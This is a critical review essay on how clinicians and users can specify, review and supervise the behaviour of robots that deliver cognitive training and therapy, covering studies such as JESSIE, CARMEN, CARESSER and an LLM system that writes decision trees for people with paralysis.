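Nobody with MCI used the robot in the JESSIE study. In *Cognitively Assistive Robots at Home*, Kubota, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2022) then asked six clinical researchers and three men with MCI how a robot might deliver cognitive training at home. One clinician said that people sometimes choose goals they can't reach, such as remembering every appointment next week, and that clinicians then help them choose more realistic ones. One of the men said that he had no cognitive issues and did not need reminders. A robot that followed only his account would have little to offer him, but following only his clinician's would mean treating a problem he denies having.

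The laboratory's next robot delivered the training without a clinician present. *CARMEN* (Bouzida, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) describes a tabletop robot with an animated face and a tablet. Each session has six stages in a fixed order: a greeting, an overview of the day's strategy, instructions, an activity, feedback and a conclusion. Engineers wrote this sequence directly, and Bouzida and colleagues mention neither cards nor synthesis. Kubota's dissertation, *Enabling Longitudinal Personalized Behavior Adaptation for Cognitively Assistive Robots*, nevertheless presents JESSIE and CARMEN as part of one effort to build robots that use clinicians' knowledge and adapt to people at home.

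CARMEN takes input only from the tablet, which removes most of the risk of misreading a person's engagement, but participants spoke to the robot and got no answer.

Configuration files contain descriptions of the strategies, examples of their use in daily life, the matching activities and the order of the training. A clinician could probably read one and notice a missing example. In the study, though, clinicians suggested changes and the researchers made them. The people using the robot could move through the sessions at their own pace but did not edit the training.

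Three clinicians first took the robot home for a week and completed the training themselves. They thought that sorting things into categories needed more explanation, and that weighing pros and cons might be too hard to do with a robot. They also disliked that the robot's face was always on. The researchers added an example, removed the pros-and-cons strategy and made the face go dark when the robot was idle. They also added a timer to the brainstorming exercise so people would push themselves instead of skipping ahead.

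This comes close to a reviewable policy. The clinicians tried the robot, found faults and got them corrected before any patient used it. But they found the faults by living with the robot rather than by reading its rules. They also depended on researchers to make the changes, and a clinic that bought the robot might not have such help.

Three people with MCI then had CARMEN at home for a week each. Two completed the training, and the third finished five of nine sessions. He had Parkinson's disease, which the researchers had not known when the study began, and they suspect it made the robot and workbook physically difficult to use. The participants' average SUS score was 66.67, compared with 74.16 from the clinicians. The man with Parkinson's said the robot was simple to operate but the exercises were hard, so the participants' scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the exercises.

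One participant used the mindfulness exercise to get to sleep, and used a technique from the training to memorise a weekly Bible verse, which they had not even tried to do before. This is encouraging, but a week with three people and no comparison group is too little evidence to tell whether the training improved anyone's memory. The same participant wrote that the time limit in the brainstorming exercise made them anxious. The timer was a response to a real weakness the clinicians had found in their review, but it caused a problem that appeared only when someone with MCI used it.

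The man with Parkinson's complained that the robot offered no help when he got stuck on an exercise in which he had to invent an acronym. He suggested that it could list words beginning with the letter he needed. An occupational therapist would recognise this as a level of assistance between repeating the instructions and giving the answer. CARMEN's policy covered what to practise and when to move on, but had no such level for someone who couldn't continue.

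Bouzida and colleagues considered using an LLM so the robot could hold conversations. They were wary because the LLM might make up information about a strategy, and because people with MCI are more vulnerable to manipulation by technology.

### PODER: people with MCI as programmers

The person the robot is meant to help may know things about a good reaction that a clinician doesn't. In *PODER*, Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues (2025) had seven people aged 62 to 91 program the CARMEN robot. Six had MCI and one had just been diagnosed with dementia. Each worked with researchers for at least an hour and a half. They could draw a face for the robot, write its words on paper and move its head by hand. They then built the program from blocks on a computer screen, with the researchers' help, and watched the robot perform it.

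The researchers asked how the robot should respond after a good memory game, after a week of disappointing training results, and after a stressful day. A fan of the film *Top Gun* had the robot show fireworks and wink when he did well. Another man wanted a celebration with confetti when he was frustrated, and confirmed this when the researchers checked. A clinician would probably have specified a break or gentle encouragement, and could not have learned from the cards or the formulas that this was wrong for him.

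PODER has blocks for speech, pictures, facial expressions, movements, delays and repetition, but none for a condition or a sensor reading. The participants therefore programmed what the robot does in a situation, while the researchers' scenarios specified the situation itself. An engineer would still have to write the policy that detects frustration and decides when to trigger the confetti. One participant imagined a robot that announces his medication at three o'clock and praises him when he says he has taken it. The blocks can't express that rule, because the robot has to wait for his answer. The rule would also have the same weakness as the WPI robot's rule for stopping, because both rely on the word of the person taking the medicine.

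The participants enjoyed the sessions, and several felt more confident about technology afterwards. They gave PODER an average score of 68.21 on the System Usability Scale (SUS). One man was surprised to hear that he had programmed a robot. A researcher helped throughout, so it is unclear how much the participants could have done alone. Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues recognise that roboticists can't provide this help indefinitely, and suggest training community health workers to do it.

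The group has since continued with design by hand. *Robot Characters* (Cruz-Sandoval, Kubota and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board and stickers that people use to choose a robot's appearance, way of communicating, interests and attitudes. Robots have also delivered unsupervised training at home to people with more severe impairment. In *Co-STAR* (2026), a robot delivered cognitive stimulation therapy by itself for a week in the homes of people with dementia. The paper cites CARMEN as the earlier study that did something similar, in people with MCI.

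### Cards, controller or behaviour

Of the three things that a clinician who uses JESSIE might review, the cards are the easiest. A colleague could look over eight of them in a minute and notice, for example, that the robot congratulates the patient whatever the score. But the cards don't show the assumptions or how a game calculates the score.

The clinicians were not shown the controller. The synthesis software stores it in a symbolic form that a computer can search quickly, but a person would struggle to follow it from situation to action, so seeing it would not have helped them much.

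The cards are more trustworthy than a post-hoc explanation because they exist before the controller does, and the controller must satisfy them. But they don't fully describe the policy. Many controllers can satisfy the same cards, including the one that hardly ever stops the music, and the clinician can't tell from the table which one the software selected.

She can also watch the robot. Participants in the JESSIE study spent an average of 12 minutes 35 seconds watching, more than five times as long as they spent arranging the cards. Watching would reveal a voice that was too fast or an exercise that went on too long, but it shows only one session. In the example with seven activities and a reaction to touch, she would not see 127 other patterns.

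Software could show the clinician better sessions by generating two short ones that both satisfy her cards and differ only in whether the music stops or continues when the woman becomes engaged. The clinician would pick the one she meant, and the software could add the missing formula without her having to read any logic. This would not catch the problem with the closed eyes, because the generated sessions would assume that every sensor reading is correct.

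## Therapists who teach and supervise the robot's choice of help

Clinicians who used JESSIE had to state in advance what the robot should do. Much of a therapist's judgement is hard to put in that form, because she chooses between giving a hint and pointing in a second or two, when someone reaches for the wrong piece. In learning from demonstration, she instead does the robot's task herself, and software derives a policy from the record of what she did. She can also supervise the robot once it is working. Three projects from around 2022 differ mainly in whether the therapist has control before the robot starts, at each of its decisions, or between sessions.

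### CARESSER: teaching before the robot starts

Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, taught a robot to help people with mild dementia or MCI through a sorting exercise. The patient sits at a board with 15 numbered tokens and has to place five of them in order, for example the odd numbers from highest to lowest. The researchers first watched a therapist from a Barcelona memory clinic give such exercises to 11 patients. With the clinic's staff, they then settled on seven assistance levels:

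- 0: say that it is the patient's turn
- 1: encourage the patient
- 2: repeat the rule of the exercise
- 3: point to the row that holds the right token
- 4: point to the area around the token
- 5: point to the token
- 6: pick up the token and offer it

After four failed attempts at one token, the robot places it for the patient. The researchers added level 2 after seeing how often people with dementia forgot what to do, and it later worked best for patients who were stuck.

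The board registers every token that a patient lifts or puts down. The robot doesn't use speech or image recognition, which the researchers considered too unreliable for these patients, although most of the patients tried to talk to it. Its record of a patient therefore contains only whether each move was right, wrong or too late, how quickly the patient made it, which attempt it was, how far the exercise had progressed, and what help the patient had received.

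The policy starts from a questionnaire in which the therapist rates, from 0 to 5, how likely the patient is to make a correct move on each successive attempt, and indicates what help he would give. Software converts a score of 1 into a probability of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 between a wrong move and no move. The therapist then does six exercises with the patient while an experimenter labels each level of help. From the questionnaire and the exercises, the software builds one model of how the patient responds to each level of help and another of which level the therapist gives at each point. A simulator runs the two models together to generate far more exercises than a patient could complete.

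These simulated exercises record what the therapist does, but not what he is trying to achieve. Software that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, which scores how good each result is. Engineers usually write this function, but CARESSER infers it from the therapist's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose that after a wrong move, repeating the rule leads to a correct move half the time, and pointing to the token does so 90 per cent of the time. If a correct move is worth 1 and help carries no penalty, the robot should always point. If pointing is penalised by *c* more than repeating the rule, it is worth 0.9 − *c*, against 0.5 for repeating the rule. A therapist who usually repeats the rule is therefore acting as if *c* were above 0.4.

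The real algorithm weighs several features together, including the number of attempts, the level of help and the distance from the finished exercise. It adjusts the weights until this holds for every feature:

average under the robot's policy = average in the therapist's simulated exercises

A standard calculation then finds the level of help with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the exercise. It does this for each of 36 situations (three stages × four attempts × three possible results of the last move).

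The software repeats the whole process after each session with the robot, and updates its models like this:

new probability = 0.4 × old probability + 0.6 × share in the latest session

If the patient is doing clearly better than with the human therapist, the simulator also shifts towards less help, and if worse, towards more.

### Twenty-two patients and one therapist

Ten people with mild cognitive impairment and 12 with mild dementia completed the study. Each did six exercises with the therapist and, about a week later, six with the robot. The therapist sat behind the patient and rated the robot's choices of help from 1 to 5. His average rating rose from 3.51 in the first session to 4.77 in the last. A perfect exercise takes five attempts. Patients needed 9.42 per exercise with the robot and 11.55 with the therapist, although the robot gave less specific help. It used levels 3 to 6 in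 34 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the therapist.

Every patient worked with the therapist first, so practice may explain much of this. Andriella and colleagues think it unlikely, because the patients already knew such exercises and would have forgotten the numbers after a week. But people can get better at applying a rule without remembering the numbers. Practice could also explain why patients' scores varied less from session to session with the robot (a standard deviation of 1.73, against 2.34). The researchers count this as a success because training should be neither too easy nor too hard. But if patients improved during the first six exercises and then levelled off, their scores would have been steadier with the robot whatever it did. Steady scores also don't show that the difficulty is right, since someone who fails every time has steady scores too.

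The rising ratings are better evidence, but they show only that the robot came to suit one man, who had also taught it. The researchers acknowledge that another therapist might have preferred different help. This therapist's ratings did not improve the policy, because the software learns only from the session log. After each session, it updates its model of the therapist with the robot's own choices. By the sixth session, five updates have reduced the direct weight of his questionnaire and demonstrations to 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. He still has an indirect influence, since the robot's early choices came from his, but the robot is increasingly learning from itself. Six sessions are too few to tell whether its help would eventually drift away from anything he would have chosen.

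The simulator is less well tested than it appears. It predicted an average of 10.68 attempts with the robot, and the real average was 9.42. The researchers treat the lack of a significant difference as support for the simulator, but a study of this size can easily miss a gap like that, and the prediction was closer to the patients' results with the human therapist. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, give a more general reason for caution. They tested robots that offer unprompted help on a simulated person who adapted to the robot, and some earlier methods made more work than they saved.

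### What the therapist could have read

CARESSER's finished policy is a table of 36 rows that would fit on a sheet of paper. Each row matches a situation with a level of help. For example, if the last move was wrong on the second attempt in the middle of the exercise, the robot repeats the rule. A therapist could read the table in a few minutes and mark the rows he disagreed with. Andriella and colleagues don't report that the therapist saw it, and marking a row would have had little lasting effect because the software recalculates the table after every session. He would need a way to lock certain rows as limits that later learning can't change.

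The questionnaire is even easier to check. In the published example, the probabilities of a right move, a wrong move and no move on the second attempt are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The error is probably harmless, but readers can find it because they can see the numbers. A fault in the learned reward function would be much harder to find, since its weights mean little to anyone who hasn't studied the algorithm.

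A therapist might also notice that the tables differ a lot between patients. The researchers present these differences as personalisation, and the therapist's own help did vary less between patients. But each patient makes only about 57 attempts over six sessions, spread across 36 situations, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The table doesn't cover when to help. The robot waits for a fixed time, the average of the therapist's own waits. Learning a better wait time was left for future work. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that stores when a particular user needs help, as a list of the phases of an activity and the help that is useful in each. A carer could probably read this list, although the robot isn't designed for therapy.

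The closest recent work to CARESSER concerns arm exercises. In *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) asked 33 practitioners, nearly all of them physiotherapists or occupational therapists, to act as patients with different abilities while a researcher secretly controlled the robot. They used the recordings to build a simulated patient, on which software learned how many repetitions to ask for. The engineers wrote the reward function, with a weight of 0.8 for completed repetitions and 0.2 for a moderate level of effort. A physiotherapist who thinks these weights push patients too hard can object without understanding how the software learns. But the practitioners contributed only their idea of how patients behave, not their own decisions about how much to ask of them.

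### A robot that copies the most similar past case

In applied behaviour analysis, a widely used therapy for autistic children, a therapist teaches skills through short, repeated trials. She might say "touch your head" and wait. If the child does it, she praises or rewards him. If he does nothing, she shows him the right response. If he gets it wrong, she repeats the instruction before showing him the response.

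*Transparent Learning from Demonstration for Robot-Mediated Therapy* (Tyshka and Louie, about 2022) describes a small humanoid robot that learns what help to give from an operator in another room. The robot reproduces the operator's voice and gestures. Software cuts a recording of these into separate actions and groups those that serve the same purpose, so that "good job" and "great job" should both count as praise. A person then looks through the groups and moves, hides or deletes whatever is wrong. The software had put about a quarter of the 421 actions in the wrong group, mostly because the operator praised people in so many different ways.

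The policy is a table of past cases. Each contains what the robot had already done in that trial, what the child said and did, and what the operator did next. When the robot has to choose, it looks for cases with the same history, finds the one in which the child's response was most similar, and does what the operator did then. It measures similarity with a formula like this:

distance = *a* × difference in movement + *b* × difference in words

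The more movement there is, the more *a* counts, so a child's fidgeting has little effect when the trial is about answering a question. If the nearest case is too far away, or no case has the same history, the robot marks its choice as uncertain and proposes it to the therapist. If she accepts it, the new case is added to the table.

The robot can therefore explain a choice by showing the case it copied. Suppose it asks who flies a plane, and a boy says "the pilot man". The robot praises him and shows an earlier trial in which a child said "a pilot" and the operator praised her. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this one can't identify the wrong case, because the robot took its response from the case it shows. If the therapist deleted that case, the robot would have to copy another.

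However, she can't follow every step. A neural network turns each sentence into numbers, and nobody can tell from these why it treats two answers as similar. The case also relies on speech recognition. If the boy says "a pirate" and the software transcribes this as "a pilot", the screen will show two matching answers and the praise will look sensible. A recording of his voice next to the transcript would expose the mistake. Finally, the case shows what the operator did but not why. She may have praised a wrong answer because the child had spoken for the first time that morning.

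### Twenty errors, nearly all of them confident

No children took part in the tests. For training, four adults played children and deliberately answered half the trials wrongly, providing less than an hour of demonstrations. Tyshka and Louie then tested the robot live with one adult, while an operator accepted or rejected each action it proposed. They don't say whether the operator was a therapist. The operator accepted 90.3 per cent of the proposals when the policy used the corrected groups and 80.7 per cent when it used the uncorrected ones.

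The corrections helped only with speech. Accuracy rose from 87 to 100 per cent on spoken-answer trials, but on gesture trials it was 70.4 per cent before and 66.1 after. The robot often failed to praise people who had made the right gesture. This would be a bad fault in therapy, because a child who did as he was asked would get a correction instead of a reward.

The robot's certainty ratings were also a poor guide to its errors. With the corrected groups, it made 207 proposals, and the published percentages imply 20 errors. It had marked 19 of these as certain and one as uncertain. A therapist who checked only the 60 uncertain proposals to save time would have caught one error, compared with about six if she had checked 60 at random.

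The stored cases helped Tyshka and Louie find a fault by leading them to moments when the camera had lost track of someone's arms. But Tyshka and Louie are the robot's engineers, and they say that making such models clear to therapists is a further challenge. Their laboratory's *Robot Teaching and Learning from Human Demonstration Publication List* includes a study, submitted to a 2025 conference, of whether interpretation methods help people understand a robot's failures. An Oakland University thesis, *Learning more from limited demonstrations* (2025), continues the work on learning from few examples and also uses therapy tasks.

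### A profile that the clinician approves

In both of these systems, the therapist's judgement reaches the robot through examples. Sorrentino, Fiorini and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing Care Through Robotic Assistance and Clinical Supervision*, instead had their robot reason from a written profile of the patient. The robot chooses cognitive tests and decides how to present them, and a clinician controls each stage of a repeating cycle:

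1. The robot assesses the patient and drafts a profile.
2. The clinician checks the profile.
3. The robot proposes a plan.
4. The clinician checks the plan.
5. The robot gives the exercises over a week or a month.
6. The clinician evaluates the results and updates the profile for the next cycle.

The profile scores functions such as memory, attention and hearing from 0 (no impairment) to 4 (full impairment), using a World Health Organization classification. The robot's rules treat any score above 0 as an impairment, and the robot then looks for tests that address it. Other rules use the scores to set the volume, subtitles and text size, and to decide whether the robot explains an exercise first. For example, the robot speaks louder to a patient with a mild hearing impairment.

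In the study, a robot called ASTRO gave the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short screening test for dementia, to eight residents of a care facility, aged 72 to 91. A clinician steered the robot through the questions without the residents knowing, a method called Wizard-of-Oz. The clinician later watched the videos to count how often the robot had repeated itself and to note incoherent answers. The research team converted these observations and the test scores into profiles by hand. The software then used the profiles to rank ten further tests for each resident. The clinician approved all eight profiles and found the recommendations consistent with normal practice.

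Sorrentino and colleagues don't report that the robot then gave anyone the recommended tests, so the study covers only the first four steps of the cycle. Steering the robot and watching the videos must also have taken the clinician longer than giving a short test in person.

The two residents with the lowest MMSE scores, 12 and 15 out of 30, got fewer recommendations than others who were less impaired. The designers intended this, because more tests add little when a resident's condition is already clear, and the clinician recognised it as common practice. Rules need stated reasons, because without them a relative might take a result like this for a fault.

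Other choices are more doubtful, and a careful reader can find them because they are written down. A single MMSE task, counting, affects the scores for attention, memory, calculation and higher-level thinking, so a resident who was never good at arithmetic could appear impaired in all four. In the CARESSER study, too, education strongly affected which exercises people could do, and some patients didn't know the difference between odd and even numbers. The system also classifies a memory test as an action that improves memory, which a clinician might well dispute.

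A more practical problem with the hearing rule is that ASTRO didn't test anyone's hearing or sight. The clinician instead based a general perception score on how many times ASTRO had to repeat itself, but people also ask for a question again because they have forgotten it. Two residents got the worst score, 4. Under the published rules, a patient with a serious hearing impairment should get no sound, yet the system gave both of them high volume. The clinician approved the profiles, but that doesn't show whether anyone noticed the conflict.

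Readable reasoning can also expose obvious errors. Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina (2020), in *A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation*, proposed a medication-sorting robot that explains its advice by listing the facts and rules behind it. One line of their worked example lists the user as an activity, which a reader could question without knowing anything about medicine or programming.

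Later robots for dementia care have worked more independently. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) consulted 16 carers and professionals for *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, then tried a robot with five people who had dementia. The five liked the robot, but its speech recognition often failed to recognise what they said, a problem CARESSER's designers had avoided by using a board. In *Co-STAR*, nine people with dementia completed nearly half of their scheduled sessions at home, and family members often had to help start the sessions.

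### What each moment of control costs

| Moment | Therapist's work | Errors she could catch | Errors she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | a questionnaire and at least an hour with each patient | wrong expectations of this patient | anything that changes later |
| At each decision | about 30 approvals in a session of nine trials | a wrong response, before the patient receives it | her own bad habits |
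| Between sessions | checking a profile, a plan and the results | a wrong profile or an unsuitable plan | anything missing from the record |

The figure of 30 approvals comes from the test with one adult, in which the robot made just over three proposals per trial. At that rate, a therapist would catch about three errors per session, but she would have to attend to the robot throughout. Hijaz, Korneder and Louie write in *In-the-Wild Learning from Demonstration for Therapies for Autism Spectrum Disorder* that operating a therapy robot remotely takes therapists at least as much work as giving the therapy themselves. Approving the robot's proposals takes less effort, but the therapist still can't see another child at the same time. This demand on her time matters more as robots leave the laboratory. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati reviewed 304 studies and found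 a shift from short, structured sessions towards days or weeks of use.

Suppose a woman comes to the sorting exercise without her glasses and mistakes 3s for 8s. The CARESSER questionnaire describes what she can do when she sees properly, so it doesn't reflect her difficulty that day. The robot records repeated mistakes and, after the session, gives the results a weight of 60 per cent in its model of her. Next time, with her glasses on, she may get help she doesn't need. A therapist who approves each decision would see her leaning towards the board and fetch the glasses. A clinician who reviews the results that evening could at least ask why they were so poor and, if the software allowed it, leave the session out of the model.

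A different error arises when a therapist habitually helps too soon. CARESSER would learn the habit from his demonstrations, and he would approve each early hint because he would have given it himself. The habit is easier to see between sessions, especially if a colleague compares their records and finds, for example, that he points to the token in 40 per cent of cases and she does so in 10. CARESSER already logs the figures needed for this comparison.

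Therapists' corrections are more useful if the robot also learns from them. The therapist in the CARESSER study noted what the robot should have done whenever he disagreed, but the software did not use his notes. *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for movement therapy that does learn from corrections. When the therapist corrects a patient's movement through a remote-controlled robot, the force she applies also shapes the help that the policy gives.

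Therapists could divide their time according to how much harm a mistake would do. A badly chosen hint in a sorting exercise delays the patient by a few seconds, so it makes sense for the robot to choose hints and for the therapist to review a random sample of its decisions, including those it marked as certain. Praise for a wrong answer is more serious because the child may learn that answer, so a therapist should approve each response until the robot has proved reliable with that child. At home, a relative is more likely to be present than a therapist. The relative can fetch the glasses, but someone else will have to check whether the robot is pointing to them too soon.

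## Decision trees written by a language model for people with paralysis

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), from the University of Pittsburgh, describes a system in which someone with paralysis watches a robot at work and comments on it in a few sentences of ordinary speech. An LLM then writes rules for how fast the robot moves, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far it stays from the user. The system needs much less information to start than CARESSER, which could not choose a hint until a therapist had filled in a questionnaire and worked through six exercises with the patient. Its settings govern how the robot helps rather than how much, so they are not assistance levels, but a wrong setting could frighten or injure someone who can't move out of the way.

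The rules are decision trees, branching series of yes/no questions that end in a setting. The LLM writes them in advance and is not used while the robot is working, so a carer could read all the rules before the robot moves. In the WPI study, by contrast, GPT-4o wrote its guidance during the conversation.

### From a comment to a tree

The LLM gets four texts: the user's background, such as her diagnosis and wheelchair; the phases of the task, such as driving to the counter and picking up a plate; the settings with their permitted values; and a transcript of what she said.

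Shankar and colleagues argue that turning a remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" straight into a rule for driving slowly near the user often misses what the person meant. An occupational therapist would ask why the user wants a slower robot, because the user may have a physical limitation or may not feel safe. The LLM therefore has to work through the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, the American profession's standard vocabulary, before it writes any rule. The framework has categories for a person's abilities and values (client factors), surroundings (contexts), and habits and routines (performance patterns).

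One of the researchers' examples is a comment about the robot's position. The LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns the comment to a category and then writes a "belief", which consists of a default value, any exceptions and a reason. The researchers don't say whether their sample belief comes from the same user, but it fits the comment. They publish the format for a tree but no finished example, so the last row below shows how this belief would look in that format.

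| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Comment | "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe" |
| Category | Client factors: values and beliefs |
| Belief | DEFAULT distance = medium. IF approaching user's side, THEN distance = high, BECAUSE the user feels discomfort about her personal space "due to stroke" |
| Tree | Is the robot approaching the user's side? Yes: high. No: medium. |

LLMs can lose track of details in a long prompt, so the system handles one phase of the task at a time and passes the beliefs from each phase to the next. Another prompt converts the final list into three trees, one for each setting.

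If the comment and the belief do belong together, the table shows an error in the belief. The user objected to the robot being on her left, but the belief does not specify which side. A robot that followed this tree would also keep its distance on her right, where she may want it close enough to put a plate within reach. The tree is clear, but someone who read only the tree would have no reason to suspect that the word "left" was missing.

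Having a separate tree for each setting makes the policy easier to read but makes it harder to see how the settings combine. Shankar and colleagues imagine a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. They use this example to criticise older ways of learning preferences, but their own trees could have the same problem. The speed tree could end in "high" and the notification tree in "low", which would match her separate preferences but produce the robot she dislikes. A tree could include a check on the other setting, but the LLM is unlikely to add one unless she mentions the problem. A reviewer should therefore read the three results side by side for each phase of the task.

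### What the BECAUSE clause is good for

The robot never uses the reason given in a belief, but the reason helps a reviewer check the rule. Without it, a reviewer who reads that the robot should keep a high distance cannot tell whether the rule is right. "Due to stroke" is a claim about the user, which she or her therapist can confirm or deny. In the example, she said that the robot made her feel unsafe, but did not connect this with a stroke. A therapist would want to ask about the connection, because some people stop noticing things on their left after a stroke. For such a person, extra distance might not help much, and the robot should perhaps announce itself when it comes from the left.

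Knowing the reason for a rule also helps a therapist decide when to reconsider it. Suppose two users have identical trees that keep the robot at a distance, one because she is nervous of it and the other because her wheelchair's footrests stick out. After a month, the therapist could try a shorter distance with the nervous user, but not with the other, whose footrests will still stick out.

The clause doesn't show how the LLM arrived at the rule. The LLM writes the value before the reason, so the reason may be a plausible sentence added to a value the LLM would have produced anyway. To that extent, the reason is a post-hoc explanation, with the weakness that Rudin describes. This weakness matters less here than it would for a neural network that controls the robot directly, because the robot's behaviour depends only on the tree. The reviewer needs to know whether the rule suits the user,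 and can find out by asking her.

The published tree format has no field for recording why a value was chosen. A carer who opened the file a year later would see a high distance but not the reason for it. It would be easy to add fields for the reason, the user's own words and the date.

### A judge that ignores meaning

An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so the system runs the whole process ten times. A different LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then judges the ten sets of trees. The researchers chose a judge from another company because LLMs tend to favour text from their own family of models. It checks three things:

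- Each question asks about a single observable fact.
- Each question has separate paths for yes and no.
- Every path ends in a permitted value.

For each of these, a tree starts with 5 points and loses one for each violation the judge finds, down to a minimum of 1. A perfect set of three trees therefore scores 3 × 3 × 5 = 45. The system selects the highest-scoring set, or the earliest if several tie. If none of the ten sets is perfect, it stops and asks for human review.

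The judge's prompt tells it to ignore clinical logic. These invented trees for the user who feels unsafe show what that means:

| Tree for distance | Structural score | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching her side? Yes: high. No: medium. | 15 of 15 | keeps away where she feels unsafe |
| Approaching her side? Yes: low. No: medium. | 15 of 15 | comes closest where she feels unsafe |
| Approaching her side or reaching past her? Yes: high. No: medium. | 14 of 15 | keeps away in both situations |

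The judge would accept the dangerous tree and reject the cautious one because its question combines two facts. Structural checks are still worth having, because a robot can't follow a tree with a missing branch. But other engineers measure correct structure separately from correct behavior. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) tests robot programs on 25 tasks and reports both whether a program passes its compiler and whether it does what the user asked.

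The rule for calling in a person is also weak. If half of all drafts contain a structural fault and the drafts are independent, all ten will fail only once in 1,024 runs, so a person would hardly ever see a policy before the robot used it. Comparing the drafts could also reveal unclear feedback. If seven of them keep a high distance at the user's side and three don't, her comment was probably ambiguous and somebody should ask her what she meant. Shankar and colleagues avoid majority voting because it works badly on trees with different shapes. But if the drafts could use only questions from a shared list, software could run all ten on the same situations and compare the resulting settings.

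The researchers tested the judge on 360 altered policies, which they made by planting structural faults in approved trees. The judge was 96.94 per cent accurate. Its average error was 0.0306 points, which equals the share of wrong scores, so each wrong score was off by exactly one point. A one-point error is serious if it turns a 4 into a 5, because a faulty tree then gets full marks. The overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happened. A short conventional program could find missing branches and invalid values without such errors, leaving only the wording of the questions for an LLM or a person to check.

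### Three ways of asking ten people

The ten participants had paralysis in their arms and legs from conditions such as spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48.1 out of 91 for physical abilities and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and thinking.

Participants watched videos of a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. A hidden operator controlled the arm, while the robot drove and made its announcements by itself. The robot didn't feed anyone or hand them anything. Participants then expressed their preferences in three ways, in an order that varied from person to person.

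| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | choose levels for the settings in seven situations | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Comments | speak or type freely about each phase | 6 min 16 s on average |
| Pairwise comparison | choose between two versions of the robot, up to 153 times | about 41 choices in 30 minutes, when the researchers stopped it |

At that speed, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated commenting as less demanding than pairwise comparison on every part of the NASA Task Load Index. This is good evidence against asking people with paralysis to compare every possible pair, but few designers would require that. Some methods select only the most informative pairs. The researchers consider even these methods too tiring, but did not test one.

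The questionnaire is a stronger alternative to commenting, and it took two minutes less. Participants rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding, but slightly worse for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the worse ratings to one person who was exhausted after just finishing the pairwise comparisons. Without that person's ratings, commenting scores better, but a difference that one participant can reverse is too small to show that either method is better.

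Shankar and colleagues prefer comments to questionnaires mainly because every new robot or situation needs a new questionnaire. But their system also needs a list of phases and settings for each task, and a simple program could turn that list into a questionnaire. A better argument for comments is that people can mention things nobody thought to ask about, such as the left side. Even then, the remark has to affect speed, notifications or distance, so a woman's wish to have her plate near her stronger hand can't be represented in any of the three trees. The researchers don't describe a way to tell users which remarks produced no rule.

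Short comments, by contrast, can leave too much unspecified. Participants gave between 4 and 226 words of feedback, with an average of 73. Four words can hardly specify three decision trees, so most of that person's policy must have come from the robot's defaults or the LLM's guesses. A reviewer would want to see which settings the user asked for.

The researchers compared the effort of stating preferences but not the resulting policies. They tested only people who could speak or type. People who communicate through special devices might benefit most from giving a short comment, but errors in the transcript would carry over into their decision trees.

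### What the experts checked

Two experts traced all 42 beliefs from the ten participants into the trees and found every one. The researchers describe this as "proving safe translation", but a run of 42 successes is also possible with an imperfect system. If the system loses each belief with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible (at the usual 95 per cent level) is given by:

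(1 − *p*)⁴² = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.07

With a failure rate of 7 per cent and about four beliefs per person, roughly one user in four would have at least one faulty tree. The true rate could be higher still, because the cases probably aren't independent. Each person contributed several beliefs, and the same prompts produced all the cases.

The tracing also started too late to catch some mistakes. If the LLM dropped the word "left" while writing a belief, and the tree then matched that belief, the experts would count the result as a success.

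Three occupational therapists, with an average of six years of experience, rated the LLM's reasoning in the earlier step from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the framework's sequence, used its terms correctly and relied on what the user had said. The researchers report that 93.3 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5. The therapists found small errors, such as the LLM classifying a feature of the robot as part of the user's environment.

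The therapists then rated whether the finished policies avoided physical and practical risks and whether they matched the user's preferences. The researchers report 90.0 per cent consensus but do not define consensus, and they show the ratings for each question only in charts. If consensus again means ratings of 4 or 5, and each therapist answered both questions about all ten policies, then six of the 60 ratings were lower. Those six deserve the most attention in a safety check, especially if several concern the same user. If consensus means that the therapists gave similar ratings, the figure is weaker evidence, because all three could have overlooked the same danger.

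Research on medical LLMs gives another reason to be cautious about experts' approval. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 choices that 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. Models that the clinicians often preferred could still give harmful or inaccurate answers at substantial rates. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that preference rankings can favour persuasive or well-presented answers over safer ones. The Pittsburgh therapists rated risk directly, which is better than asking what they preferred. But the reasoning they read used their own professional vocabulary, which may have made it look more careful than it was.

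The researchers could have tested the therapists as they tested the judge, by planting faults, such as swapping "high" and "low" in a few trees. This would have shown whether the therapists noticed dangerous rules. The therapists' ratings alone show that they found few problems, but not how many they would have found if there had been more.

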